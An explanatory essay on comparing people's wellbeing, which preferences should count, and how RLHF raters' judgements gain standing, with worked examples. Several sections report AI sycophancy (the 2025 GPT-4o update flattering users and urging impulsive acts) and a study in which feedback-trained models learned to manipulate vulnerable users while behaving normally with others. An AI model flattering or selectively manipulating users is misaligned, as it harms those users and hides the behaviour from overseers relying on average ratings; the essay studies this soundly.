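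This avoids both problems. Ruth can care about Cleopatra without imagining being her, and if she cares only about the criminal, she will want him to avoid prison.

One objection is that the second part explains wellbeing in terms of judgements about wellbeing. Adler replies that we can explain other properties in this way. An object is red if it looks red to normal observers, and asking people which objects look red is a sensible way to build a detector for red objects. The comparison supports using raters in principle, but it makes their task look easier than it is. Normal observers in good light nearly always agree about what is red, while even careful raters who know the same facts can disagree about which of two lives is better.

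Another objection is that a caring spectator may be paternalistic. She might think Daniel enjoys late nights too much and cares too little about his health, and so prefer a healthier life for him than he wants for himself. Adler thinks this may be acceptable, because caring about someone doesn't require accepting all their views about what is good for them. For readers who disagree, he offers a version in which Daniel's own self-interested preferences determine the ranking of his possible lives, and outside judges only compare his life with other people's.

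This division of labour is attractive because it uses outside judges only for comparisons that the subject's own preferences can't settle. It would support using patients' values to compare treatments for the same condition, while leaving comparisons between patients to outside judges. But the two parts aren't fully independent. If spectators judge that Sam is better off than Daniel would be with a bad knee, but worse off than Daniel would be with a healed one, they imply that Daniel is better off with the healed knee. That ranking has to match Daniel's own. Adler would have spectators revise their judgements when the two conflict.

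### When the spectators disagree

Harsanyi believed that everyone would ultimately have the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman argue that this is false on any ordinary understanding of "informed" and "rational". Two people can know all the facts and still disagree about whether a short, exciting life is better than a long, quiet one.

Adler considers a simple pooling rule for combining the spectators' views. One person counts as at least as well off as another only if every spectator agrees. The rule never contradicts Daniel's clear preference between two of his own possible lives, because he is one of the spectators and can block the verdict. But every other spectator can block a verdict too. If 99 of 100 spectators think that Daniel is better off than Sam and one thinks the opposite, the rule doesn't rank them. Adler's spectators are well informed and think clearly, so they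 might disagree less than real people do, but the rule would probably still leave many hard cases unranked. Adler accepts that critics may find it too incomplete to be useful, and leaves the search for other rules to future work.

Gandjour (2024) argues in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* that Adler's model, like Harsanyi's, only ranks lives by wellbeing. The clinic could know that Daniel is better off than Sam without knowing whose treatment would produce the larger gain. Adler does propose a second ranking, which orders differences in wellbeing by size, so in principle the model can also compare gains. In practice, though, spectators would find it much harder to judge whose gain is larger than to judge who is better off.

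Other philosophers reject the whole approach. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, argues that preferences can't provide a basis for comparing people's wellbeing, even if they are preferences between whole lives together with the characteristics of the people who live them. He takes this as a reason to give up the view that all information about wellbeing comes from preferences. Greaves and Lederman think that extended preferences make sense, since John can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus even though he can't choose to be either. But they argue that a theory based on them has to accept one of three bad results:

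- It overrides what people prefer for their own lives.
- It leaves a huge number of comparisons between people without an answer.
- It accepts an unattractive account of how preferences make one life better than another, in which the connection is holistic and has no firm foundation.

Adler's original proposal risks the first result because it allows paternalism, and the pooling rule risks the second. The objection is most serious for people who think wellbeing consists entirely in satisfying preferences. A hedonist can treat the spectators' answers as evidence about how two people feel, which the spectators may get right or wrong.

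Someone who keeps extended preferences still needs a way to combine them. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this leads to a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which proves that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They recommend giving up one condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count also violates this condition, which is why removing the option of an evening alone changed whether the party or dinner came first. If spectators' views were combined in a similar way, whether Daniel counts as better off than Sam could depend on which other people's lives were being ranked.

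## Which preferences should count, and should they be corrected?

Before combining people's preferences, someone has to decide which ones to include. Many preferences are about other people's lives. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences and argued that they shouldn't count, unlike personal preferences, which are about a person's own goods and opportunities. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses his example of a law school that excludes Black applicants. A white applicant might support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. If he were surveyed only on whether he supports the policy, his answer would be the same in both cases.

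### Double counting

Suppose a town has one garden plot left to give away. It would give Ann 10 units of wellbeing or Ben 6. Five neighbours will never use the plot, but each has a preference of strength 1 unit for Ben to have it.

| Preferences counted | Total if Ann gets the plot | Total if Ben gets the plot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's and Ben's | 10 | 6 |
| Ann's, Ben's and the neighbours' | 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 |

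Ann would get more out of the plot, but she loses it because Ben is better liked. Dworkin thought this spoils the main attraction of utilitarianism, that it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. He called it double counting, because Ben's claim counts once through Ben and again through his friends.

Chang objects that this description assumes what Dworkin needs to prove. Each neighbour has one preference, and the total includes it once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought leaving it out would be undercounting, because the neighbours would have no say in something they care about. We can't tell whether Dworkin or Hart is right just by adding up preferences.

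Dworkin's better argument is about the content of some external preferences. A Nazi wants Jews to have less because of who they are. If we add up preferences because everyone matters equally, we have a reason to reject a preference that depends on denying it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether counting the Nazi's preference would be a contradiction. If the Nazi's policy won, the total of everyone's preferences would justify it, not the Nazi's theory of justice. Chang also sees no strict contradiction, but he points out that the result is awkward, because a utilitarian would be making some people worse off to satisfy a political theory that the utilitarian believes is false.

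The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, because no real Nazi's desires were strong enough to outweigh the suffering of the victims. But the desires don't have to be strong if enough people share them. Suppose each member of a minority would lose 1,000 units by being expelled, and each member of the majority would gain 0.1. Expulsion then increases the total if the majority is more than 10,000 times as large as the minority. Giving hateful preferences a tenth of their normal weight only raises that threshold to 100,000, which is why Chang thinks they should count for nothing.

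### Excluding malice, and kindness with it

Harsanyi, who proposed the spectator with extended preferences, wanted to exclude only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our obligations to others rest on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards a sadist can't oblige us to help him hurt someone. The sadist's other preferences would still count.

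Applying this rule requires knowing the source of each person's utility as well as the amount. The economist Amartya Sen compared a society where the government taxes a richer person to help a poorer one with a society where it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Sen stipulated that each person has the same utility in both societies, so anyone who looks only at utilities has to rate the two as equally good. A wellbeing score has the same limitation, because it doesn't record where the satisfaction comes from.

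It is also hard to find a principle that excludes malicious preferences but keeps kind ones. Suppose two children need an operation that only one can have, and it is worth 10 units to either of them. One has six relatives who each value her getting it at 1 unit, and the other is an orphan. Counting the relatives' preferences gives her a total of 16 against his 10, so the orphan loses because fewer people love him. Harsanyi originally counted altruistic preferences as personal, but he later accepted Dworkin's view and excluded all external preferences.

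Many people find this exclusion objectionable. A father's strongest wish may be for his daughter to recover, and the rule excludes it. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi himself uses parents' sacrifices for their children to argue that people want more than their own happiness. One answer is that the daughter's recovery already counts as a benefit to her, so excluding her father's wish doesn't make her life matter less. The wish may still count in assessing how well the father's life is going, even if it shouldn't help decide which child gets the operation.

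A compromise would be to count the father's relief when she recovers, since he feels it himself, but not his wish alone. But this puts the orphan at a disadvantage again. It also brings back the problem of the sadist, whose pleasure is just as real as the father's relief.

Chang thinks Dworkin's exclusion goes too far in another way, because it also covers personal preferences that derive from moral or political ones. If environmentalists enjoy recycling because of their convictions, a planner who followed this rule would give that enjoyment no weight and try to make them recycle less. Chang would count what people want for their own lives, whatever their reasons, and exclude only their wishes about how others should live or what others should have.

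### Laundering preferences

The usual protection against hateful majorities is rights, which block certain decisions however many people want them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls this an output filter. He prefers input filters, which remove objectionable preferences before anyone adds them up, a process he calls laundering. One of his reasons is that people are humiliated when the state treats contempt for them as a legitimate consideration, even if a right protects them in the end.

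A company could use either kind of filter on a chatbot. An output filter could be a rule against insulting a minority, applied after training. An input filter could remove raters' hostile judgements before the company fits the reward model. This works only if the company can identify those judgements, and a record of which answer won doesn't include the rater's motive.

Goodin looks for reasons to ignore a preference that come from the person's other preferences, or from the decision to count preferences in the first place:

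| Reason to ignore a preference | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The choice doesn't show what the person wants | A shopper picks the wrong medicine because two boxes look alike |
| Each person would give up meddling if others did | Two neighbours dislike each other's religion, but both prefer tolerance to a fight |
| The person wishes not to have it | A smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes |
| It conflicts with the person's deeper commitments | A driver with plans for the next forty years can't be bothered with a seat belt |
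| It conflicts with the reason for counting preferences | A sadist wants help from people whose goodwill he doesn't share |

The smoker is a fairly easy case because he says what he wants to want. The driver is harder because he has never said that his plans matter more to him than the small nuisance of a seat belt. Someone else has to infer this, and could attribute preferences to him that he doesn't have.

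People's stated preferences about their own preferences can conflict. A religious woman may say that she doesn't want to doubt her faith, but also that she wants to know the truth. It isn't obvious which answer should correct the other. Lambert and colleagues note that some economists think preferences are prohibitively difficult to measure because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. RLHF doesn't account for either.

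### What the question lets in

Developers can exclude many external preferences more easily by changing the question they ask raters. If the five neighbours were raters and were asked "Which outcome do you prefer for them?", all five would choose the one in which Ben gets the plot. If they were asked "Who would gain more from the plot?", they could answer "Ann" and still hope that Ben gets it.

But asking raters who is better off doesn't keep out every external preference. A rater who disapproves of homosexuality may sincerely judge that a man with a wife is better off than an equally happy man with a husband. This is a judgement about wellbeing, but it comes from the kind of moral preference that Dworkin wanted to exclude. Raters may also find it easier to believe that people they like stand to gain more. A developer could test for these effects by changing only the spouse's sex or the person's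 name and checking whether the ratings change.

The narrower question also leaves out some things that should probably affect the decision. Ben may have been on the waiting list for ten years, while Ann applied yesterday. The neighbours may want him to have the plot because they think it is his turn. This is an external preference on Dworkin's definition, but it is also a reasonable view about fairness. A developer who asks only who would gain more has to account for fairness in some other way.

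### Correcting mistakes

Preferences about one's own life can also be a poor guide to wellbeing if they are based on mistakes. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A would cure him, but he asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the better treatment. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi thinks ethics and welfare economics should use informed preferences.

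This correction is easy to accept because it doesn't change Ron's aim, which is to get better. He is wrong only about how to do that. In other cases, more information could change a person's aim. Three well-known proposals address whose judgement should decide in those cases.

#### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill's test, from *Utilitarianism* (1861), compares two pleasures:

1. Find people who know both pleasures and can still appreciate both.
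2. Ask which they prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they are morally obliged to prefer it.
3. If all or almost all of them prefer one, it is the more desirable. If they disagree, go with the majority.

Mill's test has the advantage that researchers could carry it out. Health researchers do something similar when they question people who have been both healthy and ill, instead of asking healthy people to imagine illness.

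It is hard to decide who is competent. Mill knew that many people who enjoy poetry when young later settle for idleness and comfort. He argued that they have usually lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasure, so they are no longer competent to compare it with the lower one. That may be true of some. But if we treat choosing comfort as proof of incompetence, no evidence could show that Mill's favourite pleasures are overrated.

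A majority of judges can also be wrong about an individual. Suppose 80 of 100 people who have tried both mountain running and fishing prefer running. This is useful to someone who has tried neither, but it gives no reason for a person who has done both for years and prefers fishing to think he is mistaken.

#### Railton's informed adviser

Peter Railton's proposal, from 1986, replaces the panel of experienced people with an improved version of the person concerned. For Daniel, it works like this:

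1. Start with Daniel as he is, including his tastes, his body and his circumstances.
2. Imagine a second Daniel who has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, and who makes no errors in reasoning.
3. Ask what this informed Daniel would want the actual Daniel to want.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

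The last step is to ask what the informed Daniel wants for the actual Daniel, because the two may need different things. The informed Daniel doesn't need a knee scan, since he already knows what it would show, but he would want the actual Daniel to have one.

The adviser needs only a few facts to give advice about a swollen knee or a glass of milk. To compare whole lives, he would also need to know what each one is like to live. In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single adviser could know this.

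If the adviser tries out the lives one after another, each life leaves memories and habits that affect how he experiences the next. Some lives also depend on not knowing about the others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has no idea what options the rest of society offers. Someone who remembers being a jazz musician in New York can't find out what this Amish person's life is like from the inside.

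The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. But he would still have to compare the lives from some point of view. A life that felt peaceful when he was an Amish farmer may feel stifling once he also remembers the jazz clubs. His verdict could depend on which memories he recovered last.

Rosati adds that how an experience feels depends on the personality of the person having it. To appreciate every life, the adviser would need capacities and traits that Daniel lacks, and some of these may be incompatible in one person. The more the adviser changes, the less reason Daniel has to treat the adviser's wishes as authoritative. Sobel worries that an adviser who has known far richer lives might even want Daniel's life to end, seeing it as most of us would see life after severe brain damage.

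One reply open to a defender of Railton is that the adviser only has to want things for Daniel, given what Daniel is like, and doesn't have to want Daniel's life for himself. This deals with differences in taste, but the adviser still needs some way to decide what is good for Daniel, and we can't assume that complete knowledge would make the adviser kind. Adler's spectator cares about the subject for the subject's sake. Railton's adviser may need the same concern, in which case the theory would rest on sympathy as well as information.

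The other reply is to require less information. To decide about Saturday's run, Daniel needs to know about his knee, but not what it is like to be Amish. This reply seems better because it keeps the corrections that people find convincing and doesn't require an adviser who knows everything. But it gives up the claim that full information defines what is good for someone. Somebody also has to choose which facts are relevant, and that choice can affect the answer. For example, what a film about life after losing a leg includes can affect what its viewers prefer.

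#### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. As a procedure, it looks roughly like this:

1. Model what each person wants now, including what kind of person they want to be.
2. Predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.
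3. Look for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree.
4. Act on the wishes that agree, and leave alone the matters on which they don't.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A system that knew this would give him box B. The example of Ron's pneumonia works the same way. Yudkowsky's proposal is more ambitious than this, because the system would also predict how people would grow and influence each other over time.

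Yudkowsky distinguished three ways in which an extrapolation of a person's wishes can be a poor guide. It may be hard to predict, which he called spread. The wishes may contradict each other, which he called muddle. Or the result may be very distant from the present person, who might find it incomprehensible even after an explanation. He also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to bring one about.

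Distance directly answers the objection that the informed self is alien. If Fred would say "of course, box B" as soon as he heard where the diamond was, the correction is short. If no explanation could make him see why he should want something, the system should be much less likely to act on that preference. The weakness is that someone has to decide how to measure distance and how much is too much. Those decisions can't come from the extrapolation, because they determine how it works.

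The step that looks for agreement also has problems. As Greaves and Lederman argue, informed and rational people can still disagree about which lives are better. If their wishes mostly diverge, the system will do very little. If growing up further together makes them converge, the result may depend on who influences whom. Nobody could infer the starting wishes from behaviour alone either, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give. Nobody has built such a system, and Yudkowsky considered the 2004 proposal out of date soon after he published it. The proposal is more useful as a description of what an ideal correction might include than as a method for training a model.

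### When approval and interests come apart

Companies already have to decide how far to trust what users say they like. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

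The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented scores shows how this can happen. A candid answer gets 0.7 from the main signal and 0.5 from users' ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of w, the totals are:

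candid = 0.7(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering = 0.4(1 − w) + 0.9w

The candid and flattering answers score equally when w = 3/7, or about 43%. Training favours the candid answer below that weight and the flattering one above it. Raising the weight can therefore make training favour flattery even if nobody at the company wants it and both signals stay the same.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

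The users weren't necessarily wrong. A thumbs-up is good evidence that someone liked an answer when they read it, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence that the answer was good for them. Outside judges noticed something that the pooled ratings did not show, which is a reason to consult them. But this is one case, picked out because it went wrong, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

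The account is also limited evidence about causes. OpenAI calls its assessment early and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. It doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes, or report how much harm users suffered.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that people come to regret, but it wouldn't help someone who becomes dependent on a flattering chatbot and stays satisfied with it.

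Later experiments measured the gap more directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

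A reward model trained on those ratings would therefore give higher scores to the answers that made people less willing to make up. It is less certain that these answers left people worse off, because the experiments measured what people intended to do, not how their relationships went afterwards, and some participants may have been in the right. Still, a chatbot that flatters its users is unlikely to identify correctly which of them were.

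Average ratings can also hide harm to a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with everyone else. Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones, but a small trial that looked only at average ratings could easily miss this pattern.

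### Should preferences be the target at all?

Every correction so far is a way to improve somebody's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should aim at something other than people's preferences. They criticise the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences represent human values well enough, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people.

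A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, illustrates how the approach translates values into preferences. Fairness, for example, might become a preference for answers that avoid offensive stereotypes. Raters can compare answers on that basis, but it leaves out most of what people mean by fairness, such as taking turns or treating like cases alike. Substituting preferences for values seems to be common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, most of which don't define values and rely heavily on preferences in their place.

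Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to representing preferences by a utility function, because some values may have no common scale. Ruth may think that respecting Daniel's decision and protecting his knee both matter, yet there may be no fact about how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. A model will assign an exchange rate anyway. Rational choice theory also can't be used to judge which preferences are acceptable, because it only tests for consistency, and a sadist's preferences can be as consistent as a nurse's.

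Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate and agree on these standards. A good running coach tells Daniel that his knee isn't ready, even if he would give a thumbs-up to a more cheerful answer. Honesty is part of the coach's job, so the coach doesn't have to calculate whether it best satisfies Daniel's preferences.

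This is a good diagnosis of what went wrong with GPT-4o. OpenAI already had a written standard that discouraged sycophancy, and users' ratings pulled the model away from it. But role standards still require judgements about wellbeing. A standard that requires a coach to act in the runner's interests is no help until someone says what those interests are. The people who negotiate the standards will also bring their own preferences, including external ones, and the more powerful among them may get their way. Preferences would then influence individual answers less and the rules more.

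### The case for keeping preferences

Harsanyi defends preferences with a principle he calls preference autonomy, on which a person's own wants are the only final criterion for what is good or bad for them. He accepts that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, but he thinks this makes sense only if those wants conflict with what they want at a deeper level. Anyone who rejects the principle has to be willing to say that a life can be good for a person who, after full reflection, wants nothing in it.

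Harsanyi also limits what counts as a correction, partly by using a person's own conduct to judge which preference is deeper. A man with an addiction may decide, after careful thought, that he would be better off without the drug, and still take it whenever he feels the urge. If he seriously tries to stop, for example by seeking medical help, Harsanyi takes quitting to be his real preference. If he thinks just as carefully and decides to carry on, Harsanyi accepts that too.

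Relying on people's stated preferences also protects them from whoever would do the correcting. Suppose a chatbot predicts that Daniel would prefer to rest if he were fully informed. If he objects, the chatbot can attribute his objection to his lack of information. A company could dismiss any objection this way, and so defend whatever it wanted him to do. A system that relies on what people actually say will repeat some of their mistakes, but they can at least tell it that it is wrong.

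Even an accurate correction to a person's preferences doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. Goodin separates who knows best what is good for a person from who should decide. He thinks other people can sometimes judge a person's interests better than that person can, and he supports policies to discourage smoking partly because so many smokers try to stop and fail. Mill trusted competent judges to rank pleasures, but still denied that a person's own good is a sufficient reason to force them to do anything.

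For an AI system, the least paternalistic way to correct a preference is usually to give the person the missing information. The chatbot can tell Daniel what the scan shows and how often such injuries get worse, then help with whatever he decides. This also tests the chatbot's prediction of what he would want if he were informed. If he still wants to run after hearing everything the chatbot thought he was missing, the prediction was probably wrong, unless he is distracted, addicted or deceiving himself. The method is less useful when the person can't understand the information or there is no time to explain it.

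Some people will keep choosing what most raters would consider worse. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A model trained on comparisons of pleasantness would presumably score taking the painkillers higher than refusing them, but Freud was a doctor and knew their effects.

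## What gives raters' judgements standing, and whose do AI developers use?

People who think that Freud should have taken the painkillers would have had no right to decide the matter for him. But if a developer trains a model on their comparisons, their opinion affects what the model tells anyone who asks about pain relief, so the developer needs a reason to give it that influence. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters, each with its own reason:

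- Extension: raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to judge.
- Evidence: raters know something that the designers don't, either about a fact or about what a community thinks.
- Authority: raters represent the people whom the system affects, and have a right to a say for that reason.

These roles have different consequences when raters disagree with a designer. If raters are there to extend the designer's judgement, the designer can overrule them. If they provide evidence, the designer has a reason to reconsider. If they have authority, the designer has a reason to change the system, even while still believing they are mistaken.

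### Is this reply good for a distressed user?

Suppose Maya writes to a chatbot. Her partner has left, she has hardly slept for a week, and she thinks her friends would manage better without her. One reply comforts her and tells her that her feelings make sense. Another comforts her, asks directly whether she is thinking about suicide, and gives her a crisis line number. The chatbot's developer wants to know whether the second reply is good for her.

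The table applies Coyne's framework to this case, with a few additions, such as comparing raters' answers with what happens to users.

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Does this reply follow our policy on users in crisis? | Compare them with the designers' answers | Take the majority and treat dissent as error |
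| Evidence about a fact | Crisis counsellors, and people who have been through a crisis | Given what you know, would this reply make her safer? | Measure agreement, and compare with outcomes where possible | Take the majority, if raters' errors are independent |
| Evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find the question intrusive? | Check that the sample matches the community | Record the share who say yes |
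| Authority | A random and representative group | As a representative of the public, do you think the chatbot should ask users this? | Check that the selection and the count were fair | Use a voting rule that the developer can defend as fair |

Coyne thinks inter-rater agreement is a sensible check only for the first two rows, since disagreement in the other two needn't mean error. A developer who dropped the outliers from a representative sample would make it unrepresentative.

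If the developer asks only "Is this reply good?", some raters will think about company policy, some about Maya's safety and some about their own manners. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects it partly explains why agreement among raters is so often low in published datasets.

### Raters as stand-ins for the designers

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a clear example of extension. In 2022, its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They hired about 40 contractors, gave them written instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

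The researchers also selected contractors partly for agreement with their own judgements. In the tests Coyne describes, applicants flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. The researchers also graded the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts.

A 75% cut-off can exclude raters with quite ordinary opinions. In the DICES data, the crowd's majority answer matched that of the in-house safety experts on only 66% of the conversations, so a rater who always gave the majority answer would have missed a cut-off of 75% agreement with those experts. The tasks are different, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

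This is no objection if the aim is to reproduce the designers' judgement. Extension also keeps responsibility with the company, which can't blame raters for the result when it wrote the policy and picked them for following it. Some questions are also the company's to decide. Coyne thinks developers may decide for themselves whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since they have a legitimate interest in how their product talks and outsiders have little claim to decide it.

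A high agreement score doesn't show that Maya is safe. If the people who wrote the crisis policy have misunderstood suicidal users, careful raters will reproduce the misunderstanding and still score high on agreement.

The InstructGPT researchers also seem to have wanted outside knowledge, since they asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups. But an applicant who notices insults that the researchers miss will disagree with them about those passages, which lowers her chance of passing the test of agreement with them. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat.

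### What a majority is worth as evidence

The best-known argument for trusting a group's judgement about a fact is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is:

P(majority right) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

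C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n, and the formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half of the judges are right.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of the time | 73% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 27% | 2% |

A big enough group of judges is nearly always right if its members are slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and nearly always wrong if they are slightly less accurate. A larger group therefore can't make up for not knowing which kind of judges you have. Agreement between them doesn't show which kind they are either, because judges who are right 60% of the time agree with each other as often as judges who are right 40% of the time.

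The theorem also gives the number of less accurate raters needed to match an expert. If a crisis counsellor is right about replies like Maya's 80% of the time, a developer needs 17 independent crowdworkers who are each right 60% of the time to match her. At crowdwork rates, that might still be cheaper, provided the 17 really are independent.

Raters' errors usually won't be independent. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time on average, but their accuracy varies with the case. In two-thirds of cases nothing misleads them, and each is right 80% of the time. In the other third, one reply has an attractive feature unrelated to its safety, such as warmth, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. The majority of nine raters is then right in 98% of the ordinary cases and 2% of the misleading ones, or 66% overall, compared with 73% if their errors were independent. Adding raters barely helps,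 because even the majority of a million would be right in only two-thirds of cases.

An agreement filter doesn't help here. A case where 80% of raters tend towards the wrong answer is as likely to pass V2V's eight-out-of-nine rule as one where 80% tend towards the right answer. About a third of the labels that passed would still be wrong, each with near-unanimous support.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering answers more highly even though those answers made them less willing to repair a relationship. Raters who compare the two replies to Maya might make a similar mistake and all choose the one that feels kinder to read. They may also share the folk belief that asking someone about suicide gives them the idea. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no study in which asking had significantly increased suicidal thoughts. When research like this exists, a developer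 should give it far more weight than a poll of raters.

Recruiting different kinds of people can reduce the errors that raters share. Coyne distinguishes diversity, which means including a wide range of relevant experience, from representation, which means including groups in proportion to their size. Diversity matters more for finding harms. For example, one rater who has called a crisis line may notice that a phone number pasted under two sentences of sympathy feels dismissive. That observation is useful even if few other raters could have made it, but a majority vote would discard it, so the developer also has to ask raters for their reasons.

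Anthropic's early work on RLHF is Coyne's main example of the evidence role. In 2022, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They banned a few workers for very poor work but did not filter the rest by agreement, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would compensate. Coyne notes that the researchers discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which probably made the workers' judgements less independent.

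The workers' judgements may not have been evidence in Condorcet's sense. His jury theorem supports trusting the majority only when everyone is answering the same question, and the workers were not if each had a different idea of "harmless".

### Raters as representatives

Some questions have no correct answer for raters to identify. People could agree on how likely Maya is to hurt herself, and on how betrayed she would feel if the chatbot alerted someone without her permission, and still disagree about whether it should alert anyone. Coyne thinks the evidence role doesn't fit questions that reasonable people keep disagreeing about and that no independent standard settles.

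Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, drew a similar conclusion in 2020. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as being that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, and that a fair procedure is the way to find them. Losing a fair vote gives people a reason to accept the result that losing an argument with a company's policy team does not.

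No single crowdworker has any authority over Maya, but Coyne suggests that a group of raters can acquire some under two conditions: the group must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must agree to be bound by its decisions. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, and the argument for the first condition draws on philosophers who would choose legislators by lot instead of by election. Selection by lot gives everyone an equal chance of being chosen and produces a group that roughly resembles the people who have to live with its decisions.

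Courts already give ordinary people this kind of power by putting them on juries, an example the philosopher David Estlund uses. We have reason to obey a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because of how courts select jurors. Coyne therefore thinks the evidence and authority roles can be combined, but the authority and extension roles can't, because screening representatives for agreement with the designers removes the independence that gave them their standing.

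#### Which public, and who holds it to account?

Raters lack safeguards that juries and elected legislatures have. Jurors hear both sides and deliberate together, and a higher court can review the case. Legislators have to defend their votes and can lose their seats. A rater chooses an answer alone, and Maya can't find out who the rater was or ask for reasons. The developer pays the raters, writes the questions and can stop inviting them.

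It is also unclear whom a sample should represent. A company may offer the same chatbot in Ohio and Nairobi, and the people in a representative sample of Americans have no obvious standing to judge on behalf of a user in Kenya. A worldwide sample would give Americans very little influence over a service that affects many of them. For questions about crises, one could argue that the relevant population is people who have had one. Someone has to choose the population before sampling starts, so the people sampled can't make that choice.

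#### Majorities and minorities

A representative sample includes minorities in proportion to their size, so under majority rule they can lose every vote. If 5% of adults have recently been in a crisis like Maya's, a sample of 1,000 includes about 50 of them, and the other 950 can outvote them on how the chatbot should treat people in such a crisis. The 950 are also expressing what Dworkin calls external preferences, because they are voting on how other people should be treated.

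Averaging people's priorities gives a minority more influence than voting on each case, but still less than its share. Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton showed this in 2023 for a proposal to average people's moral preferences about self-driving cars. For example, if 70% of people care only about privacy and 30% only about safety, the two groups' priorities can be represented as directions at right angles. The average, weighted by group size, points 23 degrees away from the majority's direction. If cases are spread evenly over all directions, the minority gets its way in 23/90 = 26% of the cases where the groups disagree, which is less than its 30% share of the population. If the groups' priorities are partly opposed, at an angle of 120 degrees, the minority gets its way in 21% of those cases.

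The result assumes that people answer honestly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton also considered groups that exaggerate to pull the average towards their own view. Whenever this leads to a stable outcome, the majority gets its way on every question where the groups disagree.

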